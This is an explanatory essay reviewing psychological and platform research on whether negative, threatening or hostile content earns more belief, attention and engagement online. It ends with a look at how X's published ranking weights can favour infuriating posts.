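Most threats in a feed reach people as claims, which they can disbelieve. In *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014) extend the argument about the consequences of errors to hearsay. A person who wrongly believes that a plant is poisonous misses some food, whereas one who wrongly dismisses the warning may die. For claims about benefits, whether it is worse to ignore a true claim or follow a false one varies from case to case, so Fessler and his colleagues expected no consistent bias toward belief or disbelief. They predicted that people would believe claims about hazards more readily than claims about benefits, a tendency they call negatively biased credulity.

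To test this, Fessler and colleagues wrote each of ten facts in two ways. One version gave the percentage of people who came to harm from doing something, and the other gave the remaining percentage, who got the benefit unharmed. The participants were unpaid American volunteers who thought the statements came from news media. Each saw only one version of each fact and rated how true it was on a seven-point scale. Hazards averaged 4.74 and benefits 4.34 in the first study, with 202 people, and 4.59 and 4.16 in the second, with 977. The reported differences are 0.55 and 0.58 SD. Dividing each gap by the spread of the ratings gives slightly less, about 0.48 in both studies, which is still close to a medium effect.

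The design deals with the matching problem unusually well, because both versions describe the same fact, so neither can be truer than the other. The result also didn't depend on any single statement. But all the averages lie within a point of the middle of the scale, so the volunteers leaned only slightly towards the warnings. They may have found a warning more believable because they expect news to be about danger, in which case the bias would partly reflect what newspapers usually print.

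The experiment also does not show that error costs are the reason. Benjamin Hilbig had already found that Germans were more likely to believe negatively framed statements, and he attributed this to how easily people process them. Fessler and colleagues found that volunteers who saw the world as dangerous showed more of the bias, as their theory predicts, but the association was tiny (a standardised coefficient of 0.08). They acknowledge that believing warnings could instead lead people to see the world as dangerous.

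If readers require a little less evidence for a warning than for a tip, a writer with a weak source does better with the warning. But belief and attention are separate. A reader can believe a warning about ladder safety and find it too dull to finish, or linger over a rumour she is sure is false.

### More ways to go wrong than right

Another explanation concerns the supply of bad things rather than how readily people react to a threat. Christian Unkelbach, Hans Alves and Alex Koch argue that bad things are more varied than good things, which tend to resemble one another. For example, a healthy body temperature lies within a narrow range, but an unhealthy one can be above or below it. The imbalance grows when several things must all go right. If a journey depends on five things, each of which either works or fails, there is one way for everything to work and 31 ways for at least one thing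 to fail.

The three researchers set out the case at length in *Negativity bias, positivity bias, and valence asymmetries* (2020). Bad things are also rarer than good ones in most people's lives, and something both rare and unlike other things stands out. Chicago Booth's *Why Negative News Sticks in Our Minds* explains that people may attend closely to negative information because it is often distinctive and unusual. On this account, they needn't have inherited any special sensitivity to harm.

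If bad events are more varied than good ones, a writer would need less work to find something new. A reporter covering train delays can write about a flood, a strike or stolen cable, while trains that run on time soon provide nothing new to report. Readers are also less likely to tire of the delay stories, because each is about a different event.

The best evidence for this account comes from a kind of learning in which negativity bias fails to appear. In evaluative conditioning, an experimenter repeatedly pairs something neutral, such as an unfamiliar face, with something people like or dislike, and the neutral thing takes on some of that feeling. In *(No) Valence Asymmetries in Evaluative Conditioning*, Sperlich and Unkelbach reanalysed the data from a meta-analysis of such experiments and found no sign that disliked things had more effect than liked ones. They attribute this to experimenters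 usually showing equal numbers of each, whereas bad things are rarer outside the laboratory. They then ran preregistered studies with 785 people in which they varied how often good and bad things appeared, and the rarer kind had more effect, whether it was good or bad.

If that is right, negative signals have an advantage only while they are rare. In a feed full of insults, a kind post would stand out, and each additional insult would gain its writer less attention. An attention-driven system that kept adding negative content would gradually weaken the effect it relied on. Under the error-cost explanation, by contrast, a credible warning of serious harm should still get a reaction even if it is the tenth that day.

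Rarity probably doesn't fully explain the effect. Ito and colleagues recorded a larger brain response to negative pictures even though good and bad pictures were equally frequent in the experiment. A defender of the variety account could reply that the viewers already had a lifetime of mostly pleasant experience. But this makes the account harder to test, because its defenders can appeal to frequency in the experiment when that fits and to frequency in life when it doesn't.

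Whether there are more ways to go wrong than right also depends on how one counts. There are thousands of good recipes, while the ways to ruin a dish, such as burning, oversalting or undercooking it, may look few. For a related reason, *Valence Asymmetry in Cognition* (2026), a formal analysis of the competing theories, argues that researchers must specify exactly how they separate "good" from "bad". It proposes calling explanations "valence-driven" if they attribute the extra mental effort to badness itself, and "distinctiveness-driven" if they attribute it to standing out. Threats would have an advantage that sufficiently unusual good news couldn't match only if the valence-driven explanation were correct.

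### Mistakes that avoidance protects

A false promise is usually easier to expose than a false warning, so a liar who chooses the warning is less likely to be caught. Suppose someone posts that an ordinary new restaurant is superb. People eat there and find out that it isn't. If the post says instead that the restaurant gave several customers food poisoning, people stay away and learn nothing about the food.

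Fazio, Eiser and Shook, in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004), studied this effect with a computer game called BeanFest. Eighty-eight students had to survive on a planet of beans that differed in shape and number of speckles. Eating a good bean added 10 units of energy and eating a bad one removed 10. Every turn also used up one unit, so a player who ate nothing would slowly starve. Players could learn what a bean did only by eating it. After three rounds with 36 beans, they correctly identified 77 per cent of the bad beans but only 61 per cent of the good ones.

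Players learned the bad beans better because they saw results only for the beans they ate. A player who wrongly trusted a bad bean ate it and discovered the mistake, but a player who wrongly distrusted a good bean left it alone and stayed wrong. Fazio and colleagues also considered whether bad results made a deeper impression, but a second experiment, with 208 students, counted against this. Half the students saw what every bean would have done, including the beans they had turned down, and in that group the difference between good and bad beans disappeared. If players had simply paid more attention to bad results, they should have learned the bad beans better in this group too.

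One asymmetry remained despite the extra information. When players met new beans that looked exactly midway between a known good bean and a known bad one, they tended to call them bad, about 57 per cent of the time (converted from the average score). Partly resembling something harmful seems to count slightly more than partly resembling something good, which is closer to what must be true for a threat to be easy to signal.

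Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described the general problem as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat which has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose 100 people try a café where half the meals are good. Fifty have a bad first meal, never return, and believe that the café is always bad. The other 50 keep going until they learn that half the meals are good. On average, the 100 people believe that 25 per cent of meals are good, half the true figure, though nobody misjudged the meals they ate. Denrell later proved, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, that the bias remains even if disappointed customers only go less often.

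This explains how a false alarm can survive for years without penalty to the person who raised it. It explains less well why anyone looks at the alarm. In BeanFest, a player who avoided a bean got no information about it, but someone who scrolls past a frightening claim about a vaccine in a feed may well see somebody else's correction an hour later. To the extent that feeds supply such information unasked, they resemble the version of the game in which the learning gap vanished. False alarms are most protected from correction when readers can check them only by taking the supposed risk themselves.

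The hot stove effect can also harm the attention-driven system. A user who has a miserable first week on an app may delete it and never learn that the second week would have been pleasant. A platform that upsets newcomers would then lose people it has no later chance to win back.

### Whether alarm outlasts pleasure

Someone who has just eaten a large dinner has little interest in another, but someone who smells gas and can't find the leak keeps sniffing. If rewards generally satisfy people while unresolved threats keep them checking, a writer can use the same threat repeatedly but must keep renewing a pleasant message.

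Yartsev, John and Ayduk (2025), in *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive?*, tested part of this argument by showing people the same pictures repeatedly. Earlier experiments that directly compared positive and negative material had mostly found no clear difference in how fast reactions faded, but some had fewer than 20 participants. In the 2025 paper's first study, 104 people rated a set of photographs, and a computer picked the two that each person found most positive and the two most negative. Each picture then appeared ten times, for five seconds each time, and after every showing the participant rated how it made them feel.

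Reactions to the positive pictures started at about 20 on a 30-point scale of intensity and fell by about 0.63 points per showing, to roughly 14 by the tenth. Reactions to the negative pictures started higher, at nearly 25, and faded more slowly, even after the researchers accounted for the higher start. A preregistered second study, which showed everyone the same eight pictures, also supported the prediction.

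In the first study, highly anxious people lost their pleasure in the positive pictures considerably faster than they got used to the negative ones. People low in anxiety showed no difference between the two. So satiation may make threats take less effort to signal than rewards only when the audience is anxious. The laboratory bias towards threat also appeared only in anxious people.

The negative reactions did fade, which limits how long anyone can keep using the same alarm. Therapists rely on this fading when they treat phobias by exposing patients to what they fear. *The dynamic features of long-term habituation of negative emotions* describes the same decline, in both feelings and bodily responses, as a normal way of adapting to repeated distress.

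The photographs also left out the most important part of the argument, that the threat is unresolved. A viewer learns nothing new by looking again at a picture of an injured man. But an approaching hurricane may have changed course in the last hour, so people would probably return to that story more often than to a photograph they have already seen nine times. Uncertainty about good things makes people check as well. A football fan refreshes the score, and a man who has asked someone to dinner looks at his phone every few minutes. If people come back because a question is open, a pleasant open question should bring them back too, and suspense, rather than threat, would explain why threats are easier to signal.

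People also deal with repeated bad news by no longer following it. Those who avoid the news commonly say that it lowers their mood. Avoidance differs from habituation because the news may upset these people as much as ever, which is why they leave. Their departure complicates any judgement based on the remaining audience. Suppose a site's alarming stories drive away the 30 readers in every 100 whom they distress most. The 70 who stay will seem to have a steady appetite for alarm, and their clicks won't show that the same stories drove the others away.

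### What survives retelling

If threats take little effort to signal, they should also survive careless retelling, because a message that stays effective after several people have half remembered it takes less skill to write. Psychologists study this with transmission chains, in which one person reads a story and retells it from memory, the next person retells that version, and so on.

Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues, in *The sky is falling* (2017), had 368 people pass a story along in 92 chains of four. The story contained clearly good events, clearly bad events, and ambiguous ones. The bad events survived better than the good ones, and the ambiguous events became increasingly negative as the story passed along, so people were adding bad news as well as preserving it. The researchers had expected anxious people to show a stronger negative bias, and used videos to raise or lower participants'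 anxiety, but heightened anxiety made no difference.

*The sky is falling* (2017), a journal club discussion of the experiment at Cognition and Culture, includes two good objections. Piers Kelly asked what would have happened if participants had been told that the story was true. An invented story needs trouble to be worth telling, so participants may have kept the bad events for the sake of the plot. Thomas Müller wanted a comparison with neutral events. Some of the ambiguous events had turned positive, so he suspected that good events would also have outlasted neutral ones. In that case, part of the effect would be a preference for anything with emotional content.

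Experiments with factual material partly answer Kelly's objection. Robert Jagiello and Thomas Hills gave people balanced information about nuclear energy, which many people dread, or food additives, which they dread less. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Bad News Becomes Hysteria in Crowds*, messages contained more negative statements the further they passed from person to person, especially on the dreaded topic. Knowledge of the subject reduced the bias, but showing some people along the chain the original balanced text again did not. That failure suggests that repeating the facts may not be enough to correct a distorted warning, which would make it easier to spread than to fix.

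Fessler and colleagues looked for the effect of many such retellings in stories already in circulation. They collected 220 urban legends from the internet, leaving out those about political candidates because campaigns spread negative stories on purpose. Seven coders who didn't know the hypothesis judged whether each legend described a hazard, a benefit, both or neither. The coders found a hazard in 78 per cent of their judgements and a benefit in 24 per cent, or about three to one. Among 219 supernatural beliefs from 60 cultures, the ratio was only about one and a half to one, so beliefs about helpful spirits and gods are evidently common too. These collections show which stories lasted, but not why. A legend about a killer in the back seat, for example, may have lasted because it is fun to tell.

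Retelling in a chain also differs from sharing because participants had to pass something on, so the experiments mainly measure what people remember and how they reword it, not whether they would have chosen to repeat the story. Someone may remember the stolen passport from a friend's holiday better than the beach, but still choose to share a photograph of the beach. Stubbersfield (2022), reviewing such biases, concludes that some operate mainly through attention and memory and others mainly through the decision to share. When experimenters do offer a choice, the negative advantage can disappear. In six online studies reported in *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions reveal little preference for transmitting negative or high-arousal content*, Americans chose which short descriptions of events they would pass on. In the first two, they more often chose the positive, calmer ones.

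## Whether negative content gets more clicks, shares and comments

A system can profit from bad news only if people respond in a way the system measures. Researchers have looked for such responses in millions of real headlines and posts, and the largest studies disagree about whether negativity increases them. At one news site, negative words slightly increased clicks on headlines. Across 398 sites they made no difference on average, and on Facebook negative news posts drew fewer reactions and comments than other news posts.

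### Headline tests at Upworthy

Upworthy, a news site founded in 2012, built its audience by testing headlines. Editors commonly had to propose 25 for a story. The site showed the most promising ones to different visitors at random and compared the click-through rates. For *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues obtained records of 22,743 tests run between January 2013 and April 2015. They removed tests in which the headline stayed the same, usually because Upworthy was comparing pictures. The remaining 12,448 tests covered 53,699 headlines, more than 205 million showings and about 2.8 million clicks. The researchers planned the analysis using a smaller sample and received the main data only after a journal had provisionally accepted the plan, so they could not have chosen a method to get the result they wanted.

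A program counted the words in each headline that appeared on a standard list of positive and negative words. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3 per cent, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. These are relative changes, so one extra negative word would raise the average rate of 1.39 per cent to about 1.42 per cent, or roughly three more clicks for every 10,000 showings. No editor would notice that on a single story, but over 205 million showings it comes to more than 60,000 clicks. Length mattered more than tone. A headline 1 SD longer had about 4 per cent higher odds of a click, compared with 1.5 per cent for a headline whose share of negative words was 1 SD larger.

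Visitors were randomly assigned to headlines, but editors chose which headlines contained negative words. In one test, a headline about a rape at work and a boss who tries to silence the victim had a click-through rate of 0.92 per cent. Another headline for the same story, an appeal for people who support the troops to give up 12 minutes, had a rate of 0.21 per cent. The first headline is much more negative, but it also makes clear what the story is about. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and reading difficulty, but such adjustments can't cover every difference of this kind. Their result firmly shows that headlines with more negative words got more clicks, but it is less certain that the words caused the extra clicks.

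The Upworthy archive also turned out to have a fault. In some tests, the site had shown one headline more often than random assignment should produce. Matias, Munger and colleagues, who had published the archive, traced the likely cause in a formal correction in 2024. They think a web cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with bursts of traffic, was serving one version of a page to everybody until the copy expired, then doing the same with another version. Morning visitors might then have seen one headline and evening visitors another, so a difference in clicks could reflect the time of day rather than the headline. The fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22 per cent of the archive, all between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. Matias's team advises researchers to leave those tests out of any causal analysis. Robertson's team did so, and Matias (2024) reports that the new results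 were nearly identical.

Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, reproduced the original study's numbers exactly using its code. They then had two large language models judge whether each headline's meaning was negative or positive, instead of counting positive and negative words. Negative headlines still got more clicks, but positive headlines no longer got fewer. The apparent drop in clicks for positive headlines may therefore come from particular words. The second most common "positive" word in the Upworthy headlines was "pretty", which often means "fairly", as in "pretty awful".

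### The same kind of test at 398 sites

*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, a preprint, combines more than 150,000 randomised headline tests from 398 news platforms worldwide. On average, negative wording had no effect on engagement, but results varied widely between sites, with gains at some and losses at others.

This need not mean that the Upworthy result is wrong. Thousands of tests at one site measure the effect at that site very precisely, but they reveal nothing about how much sites differ. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effect between sites, *s* the noise in a single test and *n* the number of tests. If one randomly chosen site's result stands in for the effect at the average site, the variance of the error is:

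τ² + *s*²/*n*

Running more tests at one site reduces the sampling variance, *s*²/*n*, but not the variance between sites, τ². Suppose, for illustration, that the effect of a negative word averages zero across sites, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. More than a fifth of sites would then have an effect at least as large as Upworthy's 2.3 per cent. Data from 398 sites are therefore much stronger evidence about the effect of negative wording across the news business than 12,448 tests at one site.

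The preprint *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* attributes the differences between sites to their audiences, since neither the sites' content nor their structure accounted for them. In five preregistered experiments with 8,369 people, readers who wanted credible information took negative language as a sign that the writer was trying to manipulate them, and they engaged less, even when the topic mattered to society. For readers who wanted to enjoy themselves, the same language could make a story more appealing.

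Upworthy may well have attracted readers looking for enjoyment, which would fit that explanation, but nobody recorded what those readers wanted. Timing is a competing explanation. Robertson and colleagues found that Upworthy's click-through rates fell steadily as the site got older, and they suggest that its style of headline worked best while it was new. Negative wording may have affected readers more in 2013 than it did after they had seen thousands of similar headlines.

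### Facebook posts and shared articles

Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, examined 6,081,134 Facebook posts that 97 news organisations in the United States, Britain, Ireland, Poland, France and Spain published between January 2020 and April 2024. They trained a language model to label each post as negative or not. For a typical outlet, negative posts drew about 15 per cent fewer reactions than other posts (95 per cent confidence interval, 7 to 23 per cent) and 13 per cent fewer comments, but shares did not clearly differ. Among political posts, negative ones drew 17 per cent fewer reactions and 18 per cent fewer comments.

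Talaga and colleagues also stress that only 10 to 13 per cent of all engagement went to negative posts. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends mainly on how few negative posts there were. If a share *q* of posts is negative, and a negative post draws *r* times as much engagement as another post, the negative share of engagement is:

*qr*/(*qr* + 1 − *q*)

Their estimate of *q* is 12.6 per cent. With *r* at 0.85, negative posts' share of engagement comes to about 11 per cent. Even if each negative post had drawn 50 per cent more engagement than other posts, a large negativity effect, the share would be only about 18 per cent. The relevant test of the premise is the comparison between individual posts, in which negative news drew fewer reactions and comments.

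Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024), in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They counted the Facebook and Twitter posts that linked to each of 95,282 articles published from 2019 to 2021 by the Daily Mail, the Guardian, the New York Post and the New York Times. After adjusting for features such as length and date, they estimated that negative articles got 91 per cent more shares. The difference was 98 per cent on Facebook and 34 per cent on Twitter, and negative articles were shared more in every combination of newspaper and platform.

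Some of the conflict between these two studies comes from what they measured. Talaga and colleagues counted shares of a news organisation's own Facebook posts. Watson and colleagues counted links posted by anyone, including people who had found the article on the newspaper's site. Talaga's team also compared negative posts with all others, including neutral ones, whereas Watson's team labelled every article either negative or positive.

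The two teams also averaged their counts differently. Talaga and colleagues compared mean numbers of reactions and shares, which a few viral posts can raise a great deal. Watson and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the counts, which reduces the influence of viral articles. Suppose three positive articles get 1, 1 and 100 shares, and three negative ones get 10 each. The positive articles have the higher mean, at 34 against 10. But on the logarithmic scale that Watson's team used, the average for the positive articles is equivalent to about 6 shares, which is lower than the negative articles' 10. Both studies could be right if positive stories usually do poorly but occasionally go viral.

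### Negative wording, bad events and hostility

Researchers use the word "negative" for at least three different things. A headline such as "Four die in hotel fire" reports a bad event in a flat tone. "The council's awful new benches" has a negative tone, though hardly anything has happened. "Their voters want you to be poor" is hostile because it attacks a group of people, but researchers who count words from a list of negative terms might find few in it. Writers can easily add a word like "awful" to any headline, but they can't control whether there is a bad event to report.

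Headline tests vary the wording while keeping the story the same, so they come closest to isolating the effect of tone. Talaga's language model labelled a post negative if either the event or the journalist's wording was negative, so it didn't separate tone from subject matter. Watson and colleagues tried to separate them by scoring every word of each article against a list, but an article about a fatal fire must use words such as "killed" however calmly the reporter writes. Their result held when they adjusted for broad topics such as politics and sport, but this only partly solves the problem, because a topic like local news includes both fatal fires and village fêtes.

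The studies' disagreement isn't explained by whether they varied tone or events. Upworthy's tests and the tests at 398 sites both varied wording, but their average results differ. Talaga's and Watson's studies both mixed wording with events and got opposite results. No large study here separates the effect of describing a bad event neutrally from that of describing a neutral event negatively, so the two may have quite different effects.

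The difference between experiments and correlational studies doesn't explain the mixed results either. One randomised study found that negative wording helped, and the other found no average effect. In the correlational studies, negative articles got more shares but negative posts got fewer reactions. Study design may still affect the size of the estimates. The 91 per cent increase is far larger than anything in the headline tests, and some of it could reflect the importance of the events, because a war or an epidemic produces articles that are both negative and worth sharing. Watson's figure also compares whole articles, while Robertson's is for a single word, so they don't estimate the same effect.

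### Whether arousal explains it better

In 2012 Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman studied which New York Times articles readers emailed to one another, and concluded that arousal mattered as well as valence. Articles that evoked high-arousal emotions such as awe, anger or anxiety were more likely to reach the newspaper's most-emailed list, while sad articles were less likely to. Positive articles did better than negative ones overall, which Watson and colleagues cite as evidence against their own hypothesis.

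Robertson and colleagues predicted that words of anger, fear and sadness would all increase clicks on Upworthy's headlines, but only sad words did. The odds of a click rose by 0.7 per cent for each standard deviation increase in the share of sad words, and fell by 0.7 per cent for fearful words and 0.9 per cent for joyful words. The result for anger was inconclusive. These findings are closer to the reverse of the pattern expected if arousal drove clicks too, in which words of anger and fear would help and words of sadness would not.

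Robertson and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because clicking is private, whereas people share things partly to show others who they are, and anger may be more useful for that. This is plausible, but the emotion scores come from another word list, which can easily misclassify a headline's mood. In an exploratory analysis of combinations of emotions, outrage and disapproval were associated with more clicks, even though anger alone was not.

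The fear result also fits poorly with the theory that a hint of danger is enough to get a reaction. But Upworthy's stories were mostly about subjects like entertainment, parenting and women's rights. A fearful word in a story about somebody else's life does not warn the reader of any danger, so the tests may have included few real warnings.

Arousal is related to intensity, and for sharing there is better evidence that intensity matters in both directions. Schöne, Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Negative expressions are shared more on Twitter for public figures*, scored about 856,000 tweets from January 2019 on a scale from −1, extremely negative, to +1, extremely positive. They then fitted a curve for the number of retweets:

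*y* = *ax*² + *bx* + *c*

Here *x* is the sentiment score and *y* is a logarithmic measure of retweets. For a positive tweet at *x* and an equally extreme negative one at −*x*, the terms *ax*² and *c* are the same, so *y* for the negative tweet minus *y* for the positive one is −2*bx*. A positive *a* means that tweets with strong sentiment of either kind tend to get more retweets, and a negative *b* means that negative tweets tend to get more than equally extreme positive ones. Schöne and colleagues found that stronger sentiment went with more retweets for both public figures and ordinary users. The advantage of negative over positive tweets was larger for public figures than for ordinary users, and it was largest for politicians, followed by news outlets.

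Emotional arousal or intensity explains part of what people share, but not what they clicked at Upworthy. It also doesn't explain why negativity increases engagement so much more for politicians than for ordinary users.

### Hostility towards the other side

In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analysed 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by American news media and members of Congress. Posts about the opposing political side were shared about twice as often as posts about the writer's own side. Each word referring to the opposing side raised the odds of a share by 67 per cent, a much stronger effect than emotional language had. According to PsyPost, the increase per word was 35 to 57 per cent for news media and 65 to 180 per cent for politicians. For politicians, each negative emotional word raised the odds by only 12 to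 45 per cent.

These findings are correlations, and a mention of the other party isn't always an attack. Posts may name an opposing leader because she has just done something important, which people would have shared anyway. The reactions on Facebook do suggest hostility, since politicians' attacks on the other side attracted more "angry" reactions, while posts about their own side attracted more "love".

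Randomised headline tests provide better evidence. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* uses 43,932 of Upworthy's headlines. Negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3 per cent, and language that named a social group raised it by 5.9 per cent. Headlines with both raised it by 9.9 per cent, close to the sum of the two. Negativity about an out-group raised clicks by 14.1 per cent, but negativity about the reader's own group raised them by only 1.6 per cent.

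Criticism of other groups did much better than criticism of one's own, which suggests that much of what looks like an appetite for negativity, at least in stories about groups, is an appetite for criticism of other people, which readers may even enjoy. If negativity alone held attention, criticism of one's own group should have done at least as well, since it is arguably more threatening. The evidence comes from the same archive as Robertson's, so it has the same problem that editors chose the words, and it can't show whether readers of other sites respond the same way.

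Watson and colleagues found a similar pattern in shares. Negative articles had a larger advantage when they were mainly about politicians opposed to the newspaper's political leaning. In *Partisanship on social media*, Yu, Casas and Wojcieszak found that American politicians' posts expressed more affection for their own party than hatred of the other, but ordinary users engaged more with posts expressing hatred.

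Negative content doesn't always spread more than positive content. *What spreads more efficiently on Twitter* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study of four consecutive national elections in Spain, in which praise for a user's own party spread more efficiently than attacks on other parties, even in radical groups. The kind of content that drives engagement can also change within days. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* compared posts by American partisan accounts before and after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump on 13 July 2024 and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the election on 21 July. Hostility to the other side was ordinarily the strongest predictor of engagement for both parties, but expressions of solidarity became significantly more predictive after each party's leadership came under threat.

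Hostility helps explain why studies of politicians and partisan media tend to find large effects. It also helps explain Talaga's seemingly contradictory finding that negative political posts did worse than other political posts. Mainstream outlets publish a lot of negative political news that doesn't attack anyone their readers dislike, such as reports of a budget shortfall or a failed vote. If readers are responding to hostility, negative political news as a whole could easily get little engagement.

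### Likes, reposts and replies

Some of the responses that platforms count, such as likes, suit good news better than bad. A "like" under a report of a child's death looks callous, so a saddened reader may leave no reaction. Facebook also offers "sad" and "angry" buttons, but Talaga and colleagues had only the total number of reactions, so they could not tell whether negative posts received more of some kinds and fewer of others.

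Mohammadinodooshan and Carlsson, in *Sentiment-Driven Differential Engagement* (2025), studied each type of response on X separately. They collected 5.8 million tweets by 1,806 American news outlets from December 2022 to May 2023. A tweet that X shows to more people gets more responses of every type, so the researchers divided each tweet's interactions by its views to get the chance that someone who sees it responds.

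For each outlet, they compared the tweets of one sentiment with all its tweets, using a measure called δ. For negative tweets, δ is based on every possible pair of one negative tweet and one tweet from the whole set. It is the share of pairs in which the negative tweet has the higher response rate, minus the share in which it has the lower. For Fox News δ was 0.11, so if there were no ties the negative tweet would have the higher rate in about 55 or 56 pairs out of 100. For CNN it was 0.01, which is no real difference.

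Across all the outlets, positive and negative tweets drew equal engagement in total, and both drew more than neutral ones. But positive tweets got more likes, while negative tweets got more retweets, replies and quotes. The largest difference was in replies. Researchers would therefore have concluded that people prefer good news if they had counted only likes, and the opposite if they had counted only replies.

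The kind of response therefore explains some of the disagreement, including Talaga's finding about reactions, but it doesn't explain the finding about comments. Negative tweets got more replies on X, while posts that were not negative got more comments on Facebook. Earlier studies of Facebook also disagree. Watson and colleagues mention one in which negative articles about the European Union got more shares and reactions but no more comments, and another in which negative election posts by news media in Albania and Kosovo got fewer of all three.

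### Which audience

The clearest result in Mohammadinodooshan and Carlsson's data is that negative tweets had the strongest advantage at the 453 hyperpartisan outlets, which a media-rating site places at the far left or far right. The pattern was similar on the left and the right. At the other 1,353 outlets, positive tweets did best. This held when the researchers compared tweets on the same topic, although topic accounted for part of the hyperpartisan audience's response to negative tweets.

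The researchers also considered whether negative tweets stood out because they were rare. Hyperpartisan outlets published more of them, 29 per cent on average against 19 per cent at other outlets, and still gained more from each. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that negative content works only when it is unusual, unless these outlets' readers already had different tastes, which they may well have, since people choose which outlets to follow. The study tracked outlets, not individual readers, so it can't separate the effect of reading partisan news from the kind of person who seeks it out.

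The effect of negativity differs between audiences in nearly every large dataset. In the tests at 398 sites, the effect of negative wording varied widely from site to site. Talaga and colleagues found that the size and direction of the effect varied between outlets, and they argue that this is why narrower studies have reported significant results. Watson's team found that negative articles gained 122 per cent more Facebook shares for the two right-leaning newspapers and 70 per cent more for the two left-leaning ones, but four newspapers are too few to show that politics is the reason.

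Differences in audience are the best-supported explanation for why studies disagree, followed by differences in the type of response counted and, for political content, in hostility. Negative content does not get more engagement on the average news site, but it does in many particular cases, such as replies to a partisan outlet or shares of an attack on the opposing party. For a system that learns separately what each audience responds to, how much the effect varies may matter more than its average of zero.

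### Whether people stay

A headline can attract a click and still make the reader leave sooner. *The Paradox of Negative News* reports an experiment in which people used a social media feed containing real news that a program had classified as good or bad. They were more likely to engage with negative items at first, but this advantage faded after a few seconds, and engagement with positive news held up better over time. Studies that count only clicks may mostly measure those first moments, when negative items do best.

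A much longer experiment with real feeds gave a different answer, though it tested only toxic content, such as insults and abuse. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and colleagues had people install a browser extension that, for a randomly chosen group, hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements than the others, and what they wrote became less toxic. In an accompanying survey experiment, toxic content made people curious, and the researchers found that engagement was not a reliable guide to people's welfare.

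This is the most direct evidence that a platform can lose money by removing hostile material, because the researchers randomly chose whose feeds contained it and measured use directly. The evidence doesn't extend to bad news in general, since a polite report of an earthquake would have stayed in the feed. The experiment also didn't include people whom the abuse had already driven away, and six weeks is a short time to find out whether a calmer feed would bring them back.

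## How ranking for engagement turns a small difference into a large one

Ranking by predicted engagement favours upsetting posts if they earn slightly more of a response the formula counts. The difference can then grow, because a feed shows only the few highest-scoring posts and because readers and writers adjust to what they see there.

### How X scores a post

X, formerly Twitter, offers the clearest view of the process. It published its formula in 2023. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called this a first for a major platform. X published much more of the system in August 2026. Outsiders can't confirm that the company runs exactly this code, an objection several readers raised in the comments on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

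*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walk through the August code, sets out the steps. When someone opens the "For You" feed, the software collects a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A model then makes about sixty predictions for each post, such as the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, copy its link or report it. The software multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

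score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here *p*₁ is the predicted probability of one action, such as a like, and *w*₁ is the weight for that action. The software then adjusts the scores, for example by multiplying those of strangers' posts by 0.75 and lowering those of repeated posts by the same author. It selects 50 posts and shows 35, keeping the rest to replace any that fail a later safety check.

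Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the weights in the 13 August release. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports the bonus for replies between people who follow each other. The December figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model.

| Predicted action | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
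| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | not given |
| Reply | 5 | not given |
| Reply to an original post, when user and author follow each other | 20 | 20 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −234 |

X's ranking code multiplies each weight by the chance that a particular viewer will act. Soon after the August release, people claimed that one report cancels 468 likes, because the weight on a report (234) is 468 times the size of the weight on a like (0.5). X's engineers added a note to the code to correct this. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so across typical posts, predicted reports subtract less than half of what predicted likes add.

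The weights also change often. In the 2023 formula, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, New York University's centre for social media and politics. In August 2026, a reply was worth ten likes.

### When an angry reply outweighs a like

The following numbers are invented. A pleasant post has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 0.5 per cent chance of a reply. An infuriating post has a 3 per cent chance of each. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, the scores are:

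pleasant: 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.15

infuriating: 1 × 0.03 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.33

The infuriating post ranks higher, though users are less than a third as likely to like it. If both weights are 1, the pleasant post ranks higher, with a score of 0.105 against 0.06. If the like weight stays at 1 and the reply weight is *w*, the two posts tie when 0.10 + 0.005*w* = 0.03 + 0.03*w*, so *w* = 2.8. Above 2.8, the infuriating post ranks higher even though users behave the same way as before.

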